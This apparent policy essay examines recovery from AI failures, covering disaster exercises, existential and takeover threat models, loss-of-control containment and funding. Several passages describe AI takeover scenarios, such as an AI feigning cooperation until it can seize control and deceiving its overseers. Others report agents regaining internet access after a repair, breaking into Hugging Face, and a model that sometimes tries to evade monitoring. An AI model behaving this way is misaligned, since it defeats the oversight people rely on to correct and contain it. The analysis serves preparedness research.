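In October 2002, foam from the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank damaged one of its booster rockets. The flight succeeded, so NASA treated it as a success rather than a near miss and kept flying. Three months later, foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. The board that investigated found similarities to the Challenger disaster of 1986, so organizations can forget even what they learned from a terrible failure.

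Madsen and Desai's study was observational, and organisations that failed too often may have stopped launching, which would make the survivors look like better learners. Launch failures are also obvious and usually lead to an investigation, whereas wrong benefit decisions can go unnoticed for months. The result therefore probably applies to AI only where someone detects the failure and looks for its cause.

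Britain rehearsed for a pandemic in detail but did not act on most of the lessons. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such an event, and raised doubts about whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients early. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper leaked it.

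The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that by June 2020 Britain had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Work on the others had stalled, partly because officials moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans concentrated on flu, so completing all 22 lessons would not have been enough. It recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

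South Korea retained much more of what it learned from an earlier epidemic. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and expanded its powers to trace contacts. On 17 December 2019, the country's disease-control experts rehearsed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. Korea confirmed its first Covid case on 20 January 2020 and authorised a commercial test on 4 February.

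By the end of 2020, about 900 people had died of Covid in South Korea, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is about 30% larger. Korea had put the lessons of MERS into law and practised them, while many of Britain's own lessons remained in an unpublished report. This can't account for the whole difference in deaths, because the countries also differed in mask use, travel and the timing of their restrictions. The Korean lessons mostly concerned responding to an outbreak, so they offer less guidance on rebuilding services afterwards.

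### Exercises that test recovery

Governments have published few results from exercises on AI failures. CISA ran two in 2024 with companies and other agencies, and used them to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook deals mainly with who should share what information, which suggests that participants had found this unclear. It does not cover compensation or lost income, and neither did the priorities that participants named in RAND's 2025 exercises.

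Most of the work published in 2026 prepares for exercises. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, presents a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). Participants in the NIST workshop called for exercises with failing AI agents, partly because such failures may unfold faster than people can react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to use exercises to find gaps in its guidance.

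General exercises are useful too. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national cyber exercise that did not focus on AI, found that established relationships were essential to coordination even in a highly automated field. But an exercise doesn't test recovery if it ends once participants have contained the attack. To test it, organisers can skip ahead in the scenario and have participants do small samples of real work. The benefit office could run the following exercise in two days.

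| Moment | What the organisers announce | What participants do | What the organisers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | The AI system is off | Caseworkers assess 50 old claims by hand | Time and errors per claim |
| Day 3 | The newest backup contains errors | Engineers restore an older copy on an isolated computer | Hours, against the 24-hour objective |
| Week 3 | Three of the twelve caseworkers are ill | Managers decide which claims wait | Size of the backlog and who is in it |
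| Month 2 | The supplier offers a corrected model | Staff test it and decide whether to restart | Whether they find a fault the organisers planted |
| Month 6 | Thousands of wrongly rejected claimants still await redress | Caseworkers complete ten sample cases | Hours per case |

Even a small sample can show that a plan needs checking. With three caseworkers ill, 750 claims are waiting after ten days. If the ten redress cases take 32 hours each instead of the planned 20, a review of 10,000 cases needs 200 people for a year instead of 125. Ten cases are too few to estimate the staffing precisely, but a discussion around a table would probably have missed both problems.

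The bank, the supplier and a few claimants should take part, because the city can't test its agreements with them on its own. The organisers should decide beforehand what counts as a pass, keep the planted fault secret and change the scenario each time. Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated flu pandemic, so it didn't test whether Britain could contain a new disease early on. Each failure then needs a person responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and the office should repeat that part of the exercise within six months to see whether the fix worked.

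## Catastrophes from which recovery may be impossible

Investigations and exercises are useful only if people survive a failure and still have the power to act on what they learned. After the worst AI outcomes, everyone might be dead, or the survivors might live under AI systems or a government they can never remove. Backups, caseworkers and compensation funds would then be useless. This possibility is the strongest objection to investing in recovery.

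### Why some failures allow no second attempt

People usually handle new dangers by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and learning from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks because nobody could learn from the first failure. He defined these as risks that threaten to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. His *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the whole world. The AI might cooperate until it was strong enough to win, so people might get no clear warning until it was too late to respond.

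Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that humanity never reverses, and a permanent dystopia. People in such a dystopia may be healthy and well fed but unable to change how they are ruled. Tyrannies have so far depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders, and a tyranny that replaced them with AI would no longer have that weakness. Ord's rough judgement was that AI had about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

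Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot reliably choose the goals that result. In their view, a superintelligent AI with goals its developers did not intend would take resources that people need to live, and would win any fight over them. Engineers can practise only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must work the first time on AI that is strong enough. They think governments should therefore stop the development of superintelligence, and that planning for recovery is useless because nobody would survive to carry out the plan.

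The objection is correct if such an outcome happens, but how likely that is remains a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an argument for extinction has to explain several steps: how the harm starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why survival and recovery fail. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for every step, but their argument is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, calls the uncertainty about such outcomes deep because they would require events that are historically very rare or entirely new.

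Someone who accepts the pessimistic case still has reason to fund recovery from smaller failures. The tenant who lost her flat needs compensation whether or not a later AI could end the world. But the objection does limit what recovery spending can achieve, and a simple model shows by how much.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a danger has to break through before it kills everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps it from becoming global. The third layer, which they call resilience, lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. The chance of extinction is

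p = c · g · e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

| Case | c | g | e | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors can probably rebuild | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The same, with e halved | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Survival is very unlikely | 10% | 20% | 95% | 1.9% |
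| The same, after preparation for survival | 10% | 20% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Survival is very unlikely, but prevention halves c | 5% | 20% | 95% | 0.95% |

Halving any factor halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with a given budget. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor choice. In the table, preparation that lowers e from 95% to 90% cuts the risk by only about a twentieth, while prevention that halves c cuts it by half. Prevention is therefore far better if the two cost the same.

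The comparison changes when a planner chooses between dangers. Lowering e from 95% to 90% removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, twice as much as halving e in the first case. A small improvement against a very deadly danger can therefore be worth more than a large improvement against a milder one. The rule about halving applies only to the layers of a single danger, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not settle how to divide money between dangers.

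They also explain why e might be high for AI. To kill everyone directly, a danger has to be everywhere, travel with people wherever they go, or come from an agent that deliberately tries to reach them all. Unlike a virus, a hostile AI could search for shelters it had missed and anticipate how people plan to survive, so they classify AI as an "agency risk".

The average chance of extinction after a global AI catastrophe can hide the difference between catastrophes that leave a hostile AI and those that don't. Suppose four out of five leave none, and the chance of extinction, e, is 5% after each of these. The fifth leaves one, and e is 95%. The average is 23%, but more than four-fifths of it comes from the cases with a hostile AI. Food stores and shelters that halved the 5% but left the 95% unchanged would lower the overall chance of extinction by only about 9%, from 23% to 21%.

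Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nevertheless recommend substantial spending on all three layers when the budget is large, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer eventually run out. They also note that one disaster can weaken the defences against the next. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, happened at an airport crowded with flights diverted after a terrorist attack elsewhere. Similarly, a country still struggling to restore power after a first AI failure would be less able to stop a second. Faster recovery from survivable disasters can therefore lower c and g for a later one, even if it doesn't change e.

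### Making the impossible merely costly

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates cases in which regaining control of an AI is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". For the costly cases, governments need plans to contain the AI, remove the threat and recover. Such plans will not help when regaining control is impossible, so only work done before control is lost can make a difference.

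Gruetzemacher also separates accidental loss of control, as when many systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against them. Accidents call for automatic stops that operators can quickly reset, while an adversarial AI calls for three classes of deliberate measures that escalate in steps and stay in place until the threat is gone.

| Class | What containment disrupts | What society then has to recover from |
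|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Mainly the damage the AI did |
| 1 | Computing, networks or robots on a wider scale | The AI's damage, plus broken supply chains and lost business |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including electricity | All of this, plus interrupted food, water and medical care for possibly billions of people |

In the highest class, containment would cause much of the damage. Recovery would also have to wait, because restoring power and networks too early could let the AI start again. Gruetzemacher thinks a good recovery should restore services quickly and also preserve democratic government and people's freedom to change course later.

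His most important claim is that preparation can move cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly". People would not have to outsmart a superintelligent AI if vital systems relied on physical and mathematical limits that it could not get around. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly authorised them, and staff could keep the ability to shut down power stations by hand. The idea builds on work at RAND by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who want to close the reliable routes of attack so that an AI has to use uncertain ones, such as persuading people.

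To see why this could help, suppose an AI has to deceive 20 people, each with a 10% chance of noticing and raising the alarm. It has about a 12% chance of deceiving them all. But if a single software flaw gives it the same access, those 20 people offer no protection. The claim therefore depends on finding nearly every easy route. Gruetzemacher proposes an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, but admits it is unclear which organisation could produce one.

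In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of a repair, even though they were far from superintelligent. This is discouraging for the prospect of regaining control of a more capable system. A switch that works only by hand should be harder to get around than a software repair, but an AI can still deceive the person operating it. Preparation could probably make control recoverable in some cases where it otherwise would not be, but nobody has shown that it could do so in most of them.

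His second claim, which simple arithmetic supports, is that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. Suppose a national shutdown would do $2 trillion of damage and an uncontrolled AI would do $20 trillion. A leader who compares average losses should order the shutdown if a warning of uncontrolled AI has more than a 10% chance of being correct. If food reserves and backup power halved the shutdown's damage, the threshold would fall to 5%. But if leaders act at that threshold, as many as 19 out of 20 shutdowns could be false alarms, each costing $1 trillion.

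Gruetzemacher offers no evidence that real leaders decide this way. Fear of being wrong may hold them back more than the damage does. He says the most drastic measures require extremely high confidence in the warning and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. But his framework leaves out how to detect and verify a loss of control, and full food stores do not help a president who cannot tell whether the threat is real.

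The threshold he suggests could also delay containment until it no longer works. Under it, a class of containment becomes justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would, but an AI that is spreading quickly may have done little damage so far. The damage leaders expect from waiting is a better guide than the damage already done.

Gruetzemacher adds that strong preparation may deter a hostile AI by making it less sure of winning. This assumes that the AI has something to gain by waiting, and he acknowledges that an AI that expects to be replaced soon might take large risks.

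### Whether preparation is politically easy

Gruetzemacher considers these measures politically easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend). This claim is most convincing for automatic stops, because few people object to the ones that already halt stock trading when prices fall sharply and shut down nuclear reactors when readings become unsafe.

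Other parts of his programme would meet more resistance. He says preparing for the escalating measures would take a lot of political capital, and he considers rules on technologies with both civilian and military uses politically harder than technical safeguards. Much of the work would achieve little unless many countries took part, because AI systems can run in several countries at once.

Emergency food is probably the best test, since he considers it the easiest place to start and researchers have published on it for more than a decade. By his own account, no state has acted on their findings. A measure can go unfunded for years even if nobody opposes it, so "tractable" here seems to mean that governments could act, though there is little sign that they will.

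### Losing the ability to recover without a disaster

A society could also lose its ability to recover while everything appears to work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work people do now, they may still vote and protest, but with less leverage.

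Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people keep an income but become dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

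The benefit office could go through a small version of this. In the first year, the city dismisses its caseworkers because the AI is cheaper. After five years, nobody remembers how to assess a claim, and the rules have become too complicated to apply without AI. After fifteen years, most of the city's revenue comes from AI companies, and residents who dislike how the system treats them have little they can withhold to force a change. The recovery curve shows service at 100% throughout and no emergency begins, but the city has lost the people, money and legal powers it would need to change course.

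Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradually handing control to AI could leave humanity in a position from which it cannot recover. This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that do not, so each has a reason to hand over a little more control.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. He finds it implausible that people would slide into powerlessness without serious opposition, because they interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. He also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

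His criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. It gives less reason to think people could reverse it, because that depends on when they resist. A strike by caseworkers can stop a benefit office that employs them but not one that dismissed them ten years ago. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic power would by then be shaping politics and public opinion. Neither side has direct evidence, since both reason from history, in which every society has depended on human work.

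Delegation to AI is not in itself permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A government can check whether these still exist. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. The city could also ask, more simply, whether it could run the benefit office without AI for a month and whether the council could lawfully stop using AI there permanently.

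The caseworkers therefore have a value not counted in the cost of an outage, because they also keep open the option of giving up the AI altogether. That option offers little protection against pressure on a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, since a country that adopts them alone may fall behind, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

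### What is known about recovery from collapse

The most hopeful research on extreme disasters concerns societal collapse, in which a society loses the ability to make most industrial technology. In *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), Haydn Belfield concluded that a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be permanent, though he could not rule out either. Past recoveries give some support for this view. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the population took about two centuries to recover. Hiroshima had limited rail service within days of the atomic bomb and regained its population within about a decade.

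William MacAskill reaches a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC, but the survivors would still have tools, buildings and libraries. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez finds extinction fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, which would leave about 800,000 people. If the disaster also disrupted the climate, she expects survivors would have to live without normal farming for a decade at most.

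These precedents are much smaller than the disasters considered here. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and the Black Death killed only about a tenth of the world's people. Recovery can also be very slow. Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population. Survivors might fight each other with whatever weapons remained. MacAskill worries that people have already used up much of the easily reached coal, which would make a second industrial revolution harder.

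Researchers also disagree about what counts as recovery. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides the future into stages, from a struggle for survival, through industry and a "time of perils", to settlement beyond Earth. In such a model, rebuilding industry brings people back to the period when they can destroy themselves. If they have a 90% chance of rebuilding and then an 80% chance of getting through that period safely, their chance of doing both is 72%. Belfield is more concerned with which political systems and values would dominate a rebuilt world, because they could be much worse than today's.

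Preparation could help most directly with food. In *Feeding Everyone* (2015), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated that people could survive five years without normal harvests by converting plants and fossil fuels into food. Their methods include growing mushrooms on wood, extracting protein from leaves and feeding natural gas to edible bacteria. They assumed careful planning and global cooperation.

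A drastic shutdown to contain AI would cause a different kind of food shortage, because crops would still have sunlight but industry would stop. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Jessica Moersdorf and co-authors, estimated that worldwide yields of the main crops would fall by a third to a half once stocks of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides ran out. Edible bacteria would be of little use then, because they are made in factories. Seeds, hand tools and local food stores would be more useful.

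Most of these findings assume that whatever caused the disaster has ended. If a hostile AI is still active, some of them fail.

| Reason for hope | If the danger has ended | If a hostile AI remains active |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors live in scattered places | Some communities escape the worst | The AI can search for them |
| Machines and libraries remain | People can rebuild faster than their ancestors built | The AI may destroy or use them, and reconnecting computers may help it spread |
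| Emergency food is possible | People survive until farming recovers | Factories and transport are easy targets, though scattered stores may last |
| Recovery can take centuries | A slow recovery is still a recovery | The AI can use the same time to grow stronger |

Collapse research is most useful for disasters in which AI did the damage but no longer opposes people, such as a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help, or a shutdown that permanently removed a dangerous AI system. It is least useful to people living under a permanent tyranny, who may have good harvests and working factories but still be unable to change their government.

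## Who pays for recovery capacity, and whether it is underfunded

Practised caseworkers, clean backups and food stores all cost money years before anyone needs them. People who call this capacity underfunded may mean that societies spend little on it, that they spend less on it than on prevention, or that they spend less than would be worthwhile. Showing that spending is small requires a list of budgets and a rule for what belongs on it. Comparing it with spending on prevention requires sorting that list by purpose. Showing that more spending would be worthwhile requires estimating what the next dollar would achieve.

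Low spending on recovery does not prove that spending more would be worthwhile. The benefit office's recovery programme costs $1 million a year and saves only $0.8 million once the city tests its AI system thoroughly. A city that pays for the tests and skips the programme is therefore right to spend little on recovery, and less than it spends on prevention. Conversely, a country may spend billions on welfare and still lack a log of automated decisions, which would cost little and save years of work after a failure.

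### The known money

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest pledge. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, Observer reports, without saying how much would go to each. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* says the pledge has no time frame. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* says this money is for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion pledge would take 25 years to fulfil.

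The Foundation has paid out much less than it has pledged. Its grants totaled $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP, and about $41 million in 2025, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Giving then rose sharply. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a December news brief, reports that in eight months the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million. The brief cites the tax filing as its source, but the filing covers only 2025, so it is unclear where these figures come from. The figures also include grants for health research, such as the more than $125 million for scientific datasets announced in Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026).

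The table lists the main AI-labelled funds and sorts them by the four functions of resilience.

| Money | Amount | Status | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: health and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged in October 2025 | Unknown until the Foundation divides it |
| OpenAI Foundation: AI resilience grants | Over $130 million | Nearly final in June 2026 | Mostly resist, some absorb |
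| OpenAI Foundation: jobs and the economy | $250 million | First projects due in late 2026 | Adapt, some recover |
| OpenAI: cyberdefence | $1 billion in subsidised tools, training and support | Committed in September 2026 | Mostly resist, some recover |
| UK AI Security Institute: Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Total reached in February 2026 | Resist |
| UK AI Security Institute: systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Announced in 2024 | Mixed |

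The resilience grants go to the four areas Zaremba set out in June, none of which is recovery. The Foundation's website describes the programme as "practical technical solutions", which seems to exclude caseworkers and compensation. One grant of $17.2 million pays for faster detection of new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The recipient plans to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*. That would help health officials contain an outbreak, which is response rather than recovery.

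The jobs programme comes closer to paying for recovery. It is meant to help people and communities already losing work, as well as fund research (The Insider, *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*). OpenAI's cyberdefence commitment is for operators of essential services, such as water utilities and local governments, and the company aims to make their systems "harder to attack and easier to repair" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The Alignment Project pays for independent alignment research (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

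Without the undivided $25 billion, the table adds up to about $1.4 billion. None of it is set aside for restoring services or compensating victims, so counted strictly, recovery gets almost nothing. Counted generously, it might get half of the jobs money ($125 million), a tenth of the cyberdefence commitment ($100 million) and a tenth of the resilience grants ($13 million). That makes $238 million, or about a sixth of the total. These shares are guesses, and more than half of the $238 million comes from a jobs programme whose projects were still undecided when the Foundation announced it.

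The cyberdefence figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI is mostly giving its own products and services. If a year's access has a list price of $100,000 but costs the company $25,000 to provide, a "$1 billion" commitment costs it $250 million. A year's access could be worth more or less than either its list price or its cost to a water utility.

Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, and Australia promised A$29.9 million for its own. These institutes mainly test models and advise officials, so their budgets add little to recovery capacity.

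### What the ratios can show

Earlier figures from the American Security Project put investment in new American data centres at more than $500 billion. The $1.4 billion in the table is about 0.3% of that. This ratio is very weak evidence of whether $1.4 billion is enough, because the cost of data centres depends on their chips, buildings and power supplies, not on the harm that AI might do.

A comparison with spending on AI safety research would be more useful, but nobody outside the companies can make it properly because developers do not publish comparable totals. Some philanthropic budgets are public, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through one call for technical safety research. Developers probably spend much more on the safety of their own models, but Zaremba describes their spending only as "substantial". Prevention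 almost certainly receives more AI-labelled money than recovery, since it dominates even the public list, but how much more is unknown.

Even a precise ratio would not show whether recovery deserves a larger share. To apply the expected-loss model, a planner would need to know what another $10 million would achieve if spent on testing and what it would achieve if spent on fallbacks, and neither figure exists for AI.

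### Capacity without an AI label

Most of the people who would help after an AI failure work for organisations that have nothing to do with AI. Courts hear appeals, welfare offices pay people who lose their jobs, and technicians restore backups whatever destroyed the data. These organisations' budgets are far larger than anything in the table. The United States spends more than $30 billion a year on unemployment benefits, and Congress gave the federal Disaster Relief Fund about $20 billion in 2024. Britain spends more than £300 billion a year on social security. An American programme also gave state and local governments $1 billion over four years from 2022 to improve their cybersecurity, including their ability to recover.

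The Dutch government has budgeted €11.3 billion for redress after the childcare benefits scandal, roughly nine times the $1.4 billion. Counting only AI-labelled money would therefore badly underestimate what societies can spend on recovery. But spending on recovery is different from having the capacity for it. The Dutch state built much of that capacity only after the damage, and high spending after a failure can be a sign of poor preparation.

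General services help only when their skills and systems fit the failure. Fire crews cannot reassess a benefit claim, and an unemployment office that uses the same faulty AI cannot reliably pay the people who need support. Some losses of capacity also don't show up in budgets. If forty cities each dismiss their twelve caseworkers, they lose 480 people who know how to assess a claim, but no "AI resilience" budget falls.

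Funding for AI in public services can add to the need for such staff. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use advanced AI in areas such as public health. The projects may well improve those services. The foundations could require each city to keep a tested fallback, which would cost little while the old staff are still employed.

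The shortfall a country would face in a specific emergency is a better measure of underfunding than total spending. Suppose the forty-city failure requires 5,000 people for a year to review wrongful decisions. If tribunals, tax offices and recently retired caseworkers could supply 2,000, the country is 3,000 short. Officials can then estimate the cost of closing that gap, for example by keeping better records so that software can handle more of the cases.

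### Why recovery may get too little

Bengio and colleagues apply to resilience a well-known economic explanation for underinvestment in things that benefit many people at once. The forty cities in the earlier example all relied on the same five teams of engineers. Suppose another five teams would cost $4 million a year and save each city an average of $200,000 a year in damage. The total saving would be $8 million a year, so the teams are worth having. But no city would pay $4 million to save $200,000, and each would prefer that the other 39 split the cost.

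Developers also have too little reason to pay, because much of the damage falls on others. A developer that bears a quarter of the damage gains only 25 cents from every dollar of harm that faster recovery prevents, so it will turn down some measures that would be worthwhile for society.

Short political terms add to the problem. If the benefit system has a 4% chance of failing each year, it has an 85% chance of getting through a mayor's four-year term without failing. The mayor would have to defend spending $4 million on a recovery programme that will probably have produced nothing visible by the next election, and a successor may get the credit. Something similar happened in South Korea, where a conservative government passed many of the reforms after the MERS outbreak of 2015, but its rivals were in power when Covid arrived and won 180 of 300 seats in the parliamentary election of April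 2020.

These explanations make underinvestment likely, but they don't show how large it is. Politicians can also overspend on preventing a repeat of a recent, highly publicised disaster, which may leave less money for failures nobody has seen yet.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra's 2009 study is the best-known evidence on how elections affect disaster spending. They compared changes in the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending in American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, federal spending averaged about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Given the 15-to-1 return they estimated for preparedness, they concluded that voters push governments towards the less useful kind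 of spending.

The result for preparedness is weaker than the one for relief. The $195 million spread over some 3,100 counties is only about $63,000 each, which most voters would not notice. Larger and better-publicised spending might have earned votes. The study is also observational, and presidents may send relief to places where they expect to gain support for other reasons.

Later research casts doubt on whether voters are short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty model rational voters who still give politicians too little reason to prevent disasters. These voters can't be sure whether a preventive project is necessary or mainly benefits the politician's friends, whereas the need for help after a disaster is obvious. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that voters' gratitude for disaster relief can last beyond one election. Their *How Lasting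 Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011) estimated that relief after the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany raised the governing party's vote in affected areas by about 7 percentage points that year, and that a quarter of the gain remained in 2005.

If Gailmard and Patty are right, giving voters better information could help. A city could publish how long its fallback took to start in the last exercise, and an independent auditor could confirm the result. Voters would then have some evidence that the money produced a working fallback and not just a contract for a political ally.

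In this research, voters reward the help people receive after a disaster, but most of the capacity to provide that help has to be built beforehand, as preparedness, which voters reward less. One would therefore expect governments to announce generous support in the middle of a crisis without having planned it, as Britain did for Jaguar Land Rover. The electoral reward may also be smaller when AI harms people one at a time, because wrongly rejected claimants are scattered and may not know about each other, whereas a flood affects a whole town at once.

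### Ways to pay

Each way of paying for recovery places the cost on different people and rewards different behaviour.

| Method | Who bears the cost | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | All taxpayers | Nothing in particular | Governments can cut the budget in quiet years |
| Levy on developers | Developers, and their customers through higher prices | Safer products, but only if safer developers pay less | Regulators have to judge how risky each product is |
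| Mandatory insurance | Whoever must buy it, and their customers | Care, if the premium reflects risk | Insurers offer too little cover for the largest losses |
| Procurement rules | Public buyers, through higher prices | Products that are easy to repair or replace | They reach only suppliers to government |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Projects that appeal to donors | Donors can stop at any time |

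Taxes are the obvious way to fund courts, welfare offices and emergency cash, because people need these whatever caused their loss. A separate welfare system for victims of AI would be wasteful. But if taxes pay for everything, developers have no financial reason to reduce the harm.

A levy can give AI developers a reason to be careful if the rate depends on risk. A flat charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, but a careful developer would pay the same rate as a reckless one. As a partial precedent, the United States for decades charged oil companies a few cents a barrel to finance a fund that can pay to clean up a spill at once and then claim the money back from the company responsible. A fair charge would be harder to set for AI, because a barrel is a clear unit, while an AI query can be anything from a request for a recipe to a decision about someone's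 home.

Mandatory insurance works best for losses of moderate size. Procurement rules are better for capacity that only the supplier can provide, such as earlier versions of the model, complete logs and a tested way to leave the contract. If these rules raise the price of a $5 million contract by 2%, a city pays an extra $100,000. Smaller buyers with less bargaining power could benefit too, because a supplier that has built these features for one city can offer them to others.

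Philanthropy can pay for things no government has tried yet, such as a first exercise that includes redress, but it is a poor source of permanent salaries. The benefit office's fallback caseworkers cost $200,000 a year. To fund them indefinitely from investments that yield 4% after inflation, a donor would have to give $5 million. Doing the same for forty cities would take $200 million, more than the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June for all its resilience grants.

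The Foundation's wealth also depends heavily on AI. At the end of 2025 it held about $140 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot. A serious AI disaster could lower the value of those shares just when victims needed the money. Governments should therefore avoid relying on a developer's foundation to pay for recovery after a disaster, although grants the foundation makes beforehand do not have this problem.

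### When developers fund resilience

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and depends on it for almost all its wealth, so critics have reason to ask whose interests its grants serve. One concern is that developers will shape the agenda by choosing which subjects to fund. The foundation has little incentive to pay for lawyers who sue AI companies or investigators who examine OpenAI's own incidents. It may prefer to fund work on serious dangers that would be blamed on others, such as pathogens and foreign hackers.

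The OpenAI Foundation's record is more mixed than that suspicion suggests. It has given $50 million to 163 American non-profits, including legal aid groups that help people keep their homes or claim benefits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The grants are unrestricted, so these groups could use them to challenge automated decisions. But the fund's purpose is to explore how AI can help communities, so calling it a fund for redress would be a stretch. The Foundation also lists independent testing and stronger industry standards among its aims for model safety, and in September 2026 it added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board.

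Developers may also pass responsibility to society. OpenAI announced its $1 billion cyberdefence commitment on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it said could at times try to evade human monitoring. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier. A critic can fairly object that the company is increasing a danger and then offering discounted protection against it.

Subsidies of this kind can also bring in customers. In December OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business offered up to $25 million in credits for OpenAI's cybersecurity models, or $50,000 each for up to 500 organisations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*. The credits expire on 31 March 2027, after which an organisation that has built its defences around these models must start paying or find a replacement. It may have become more secure but also more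 reliant on one AI supplier.

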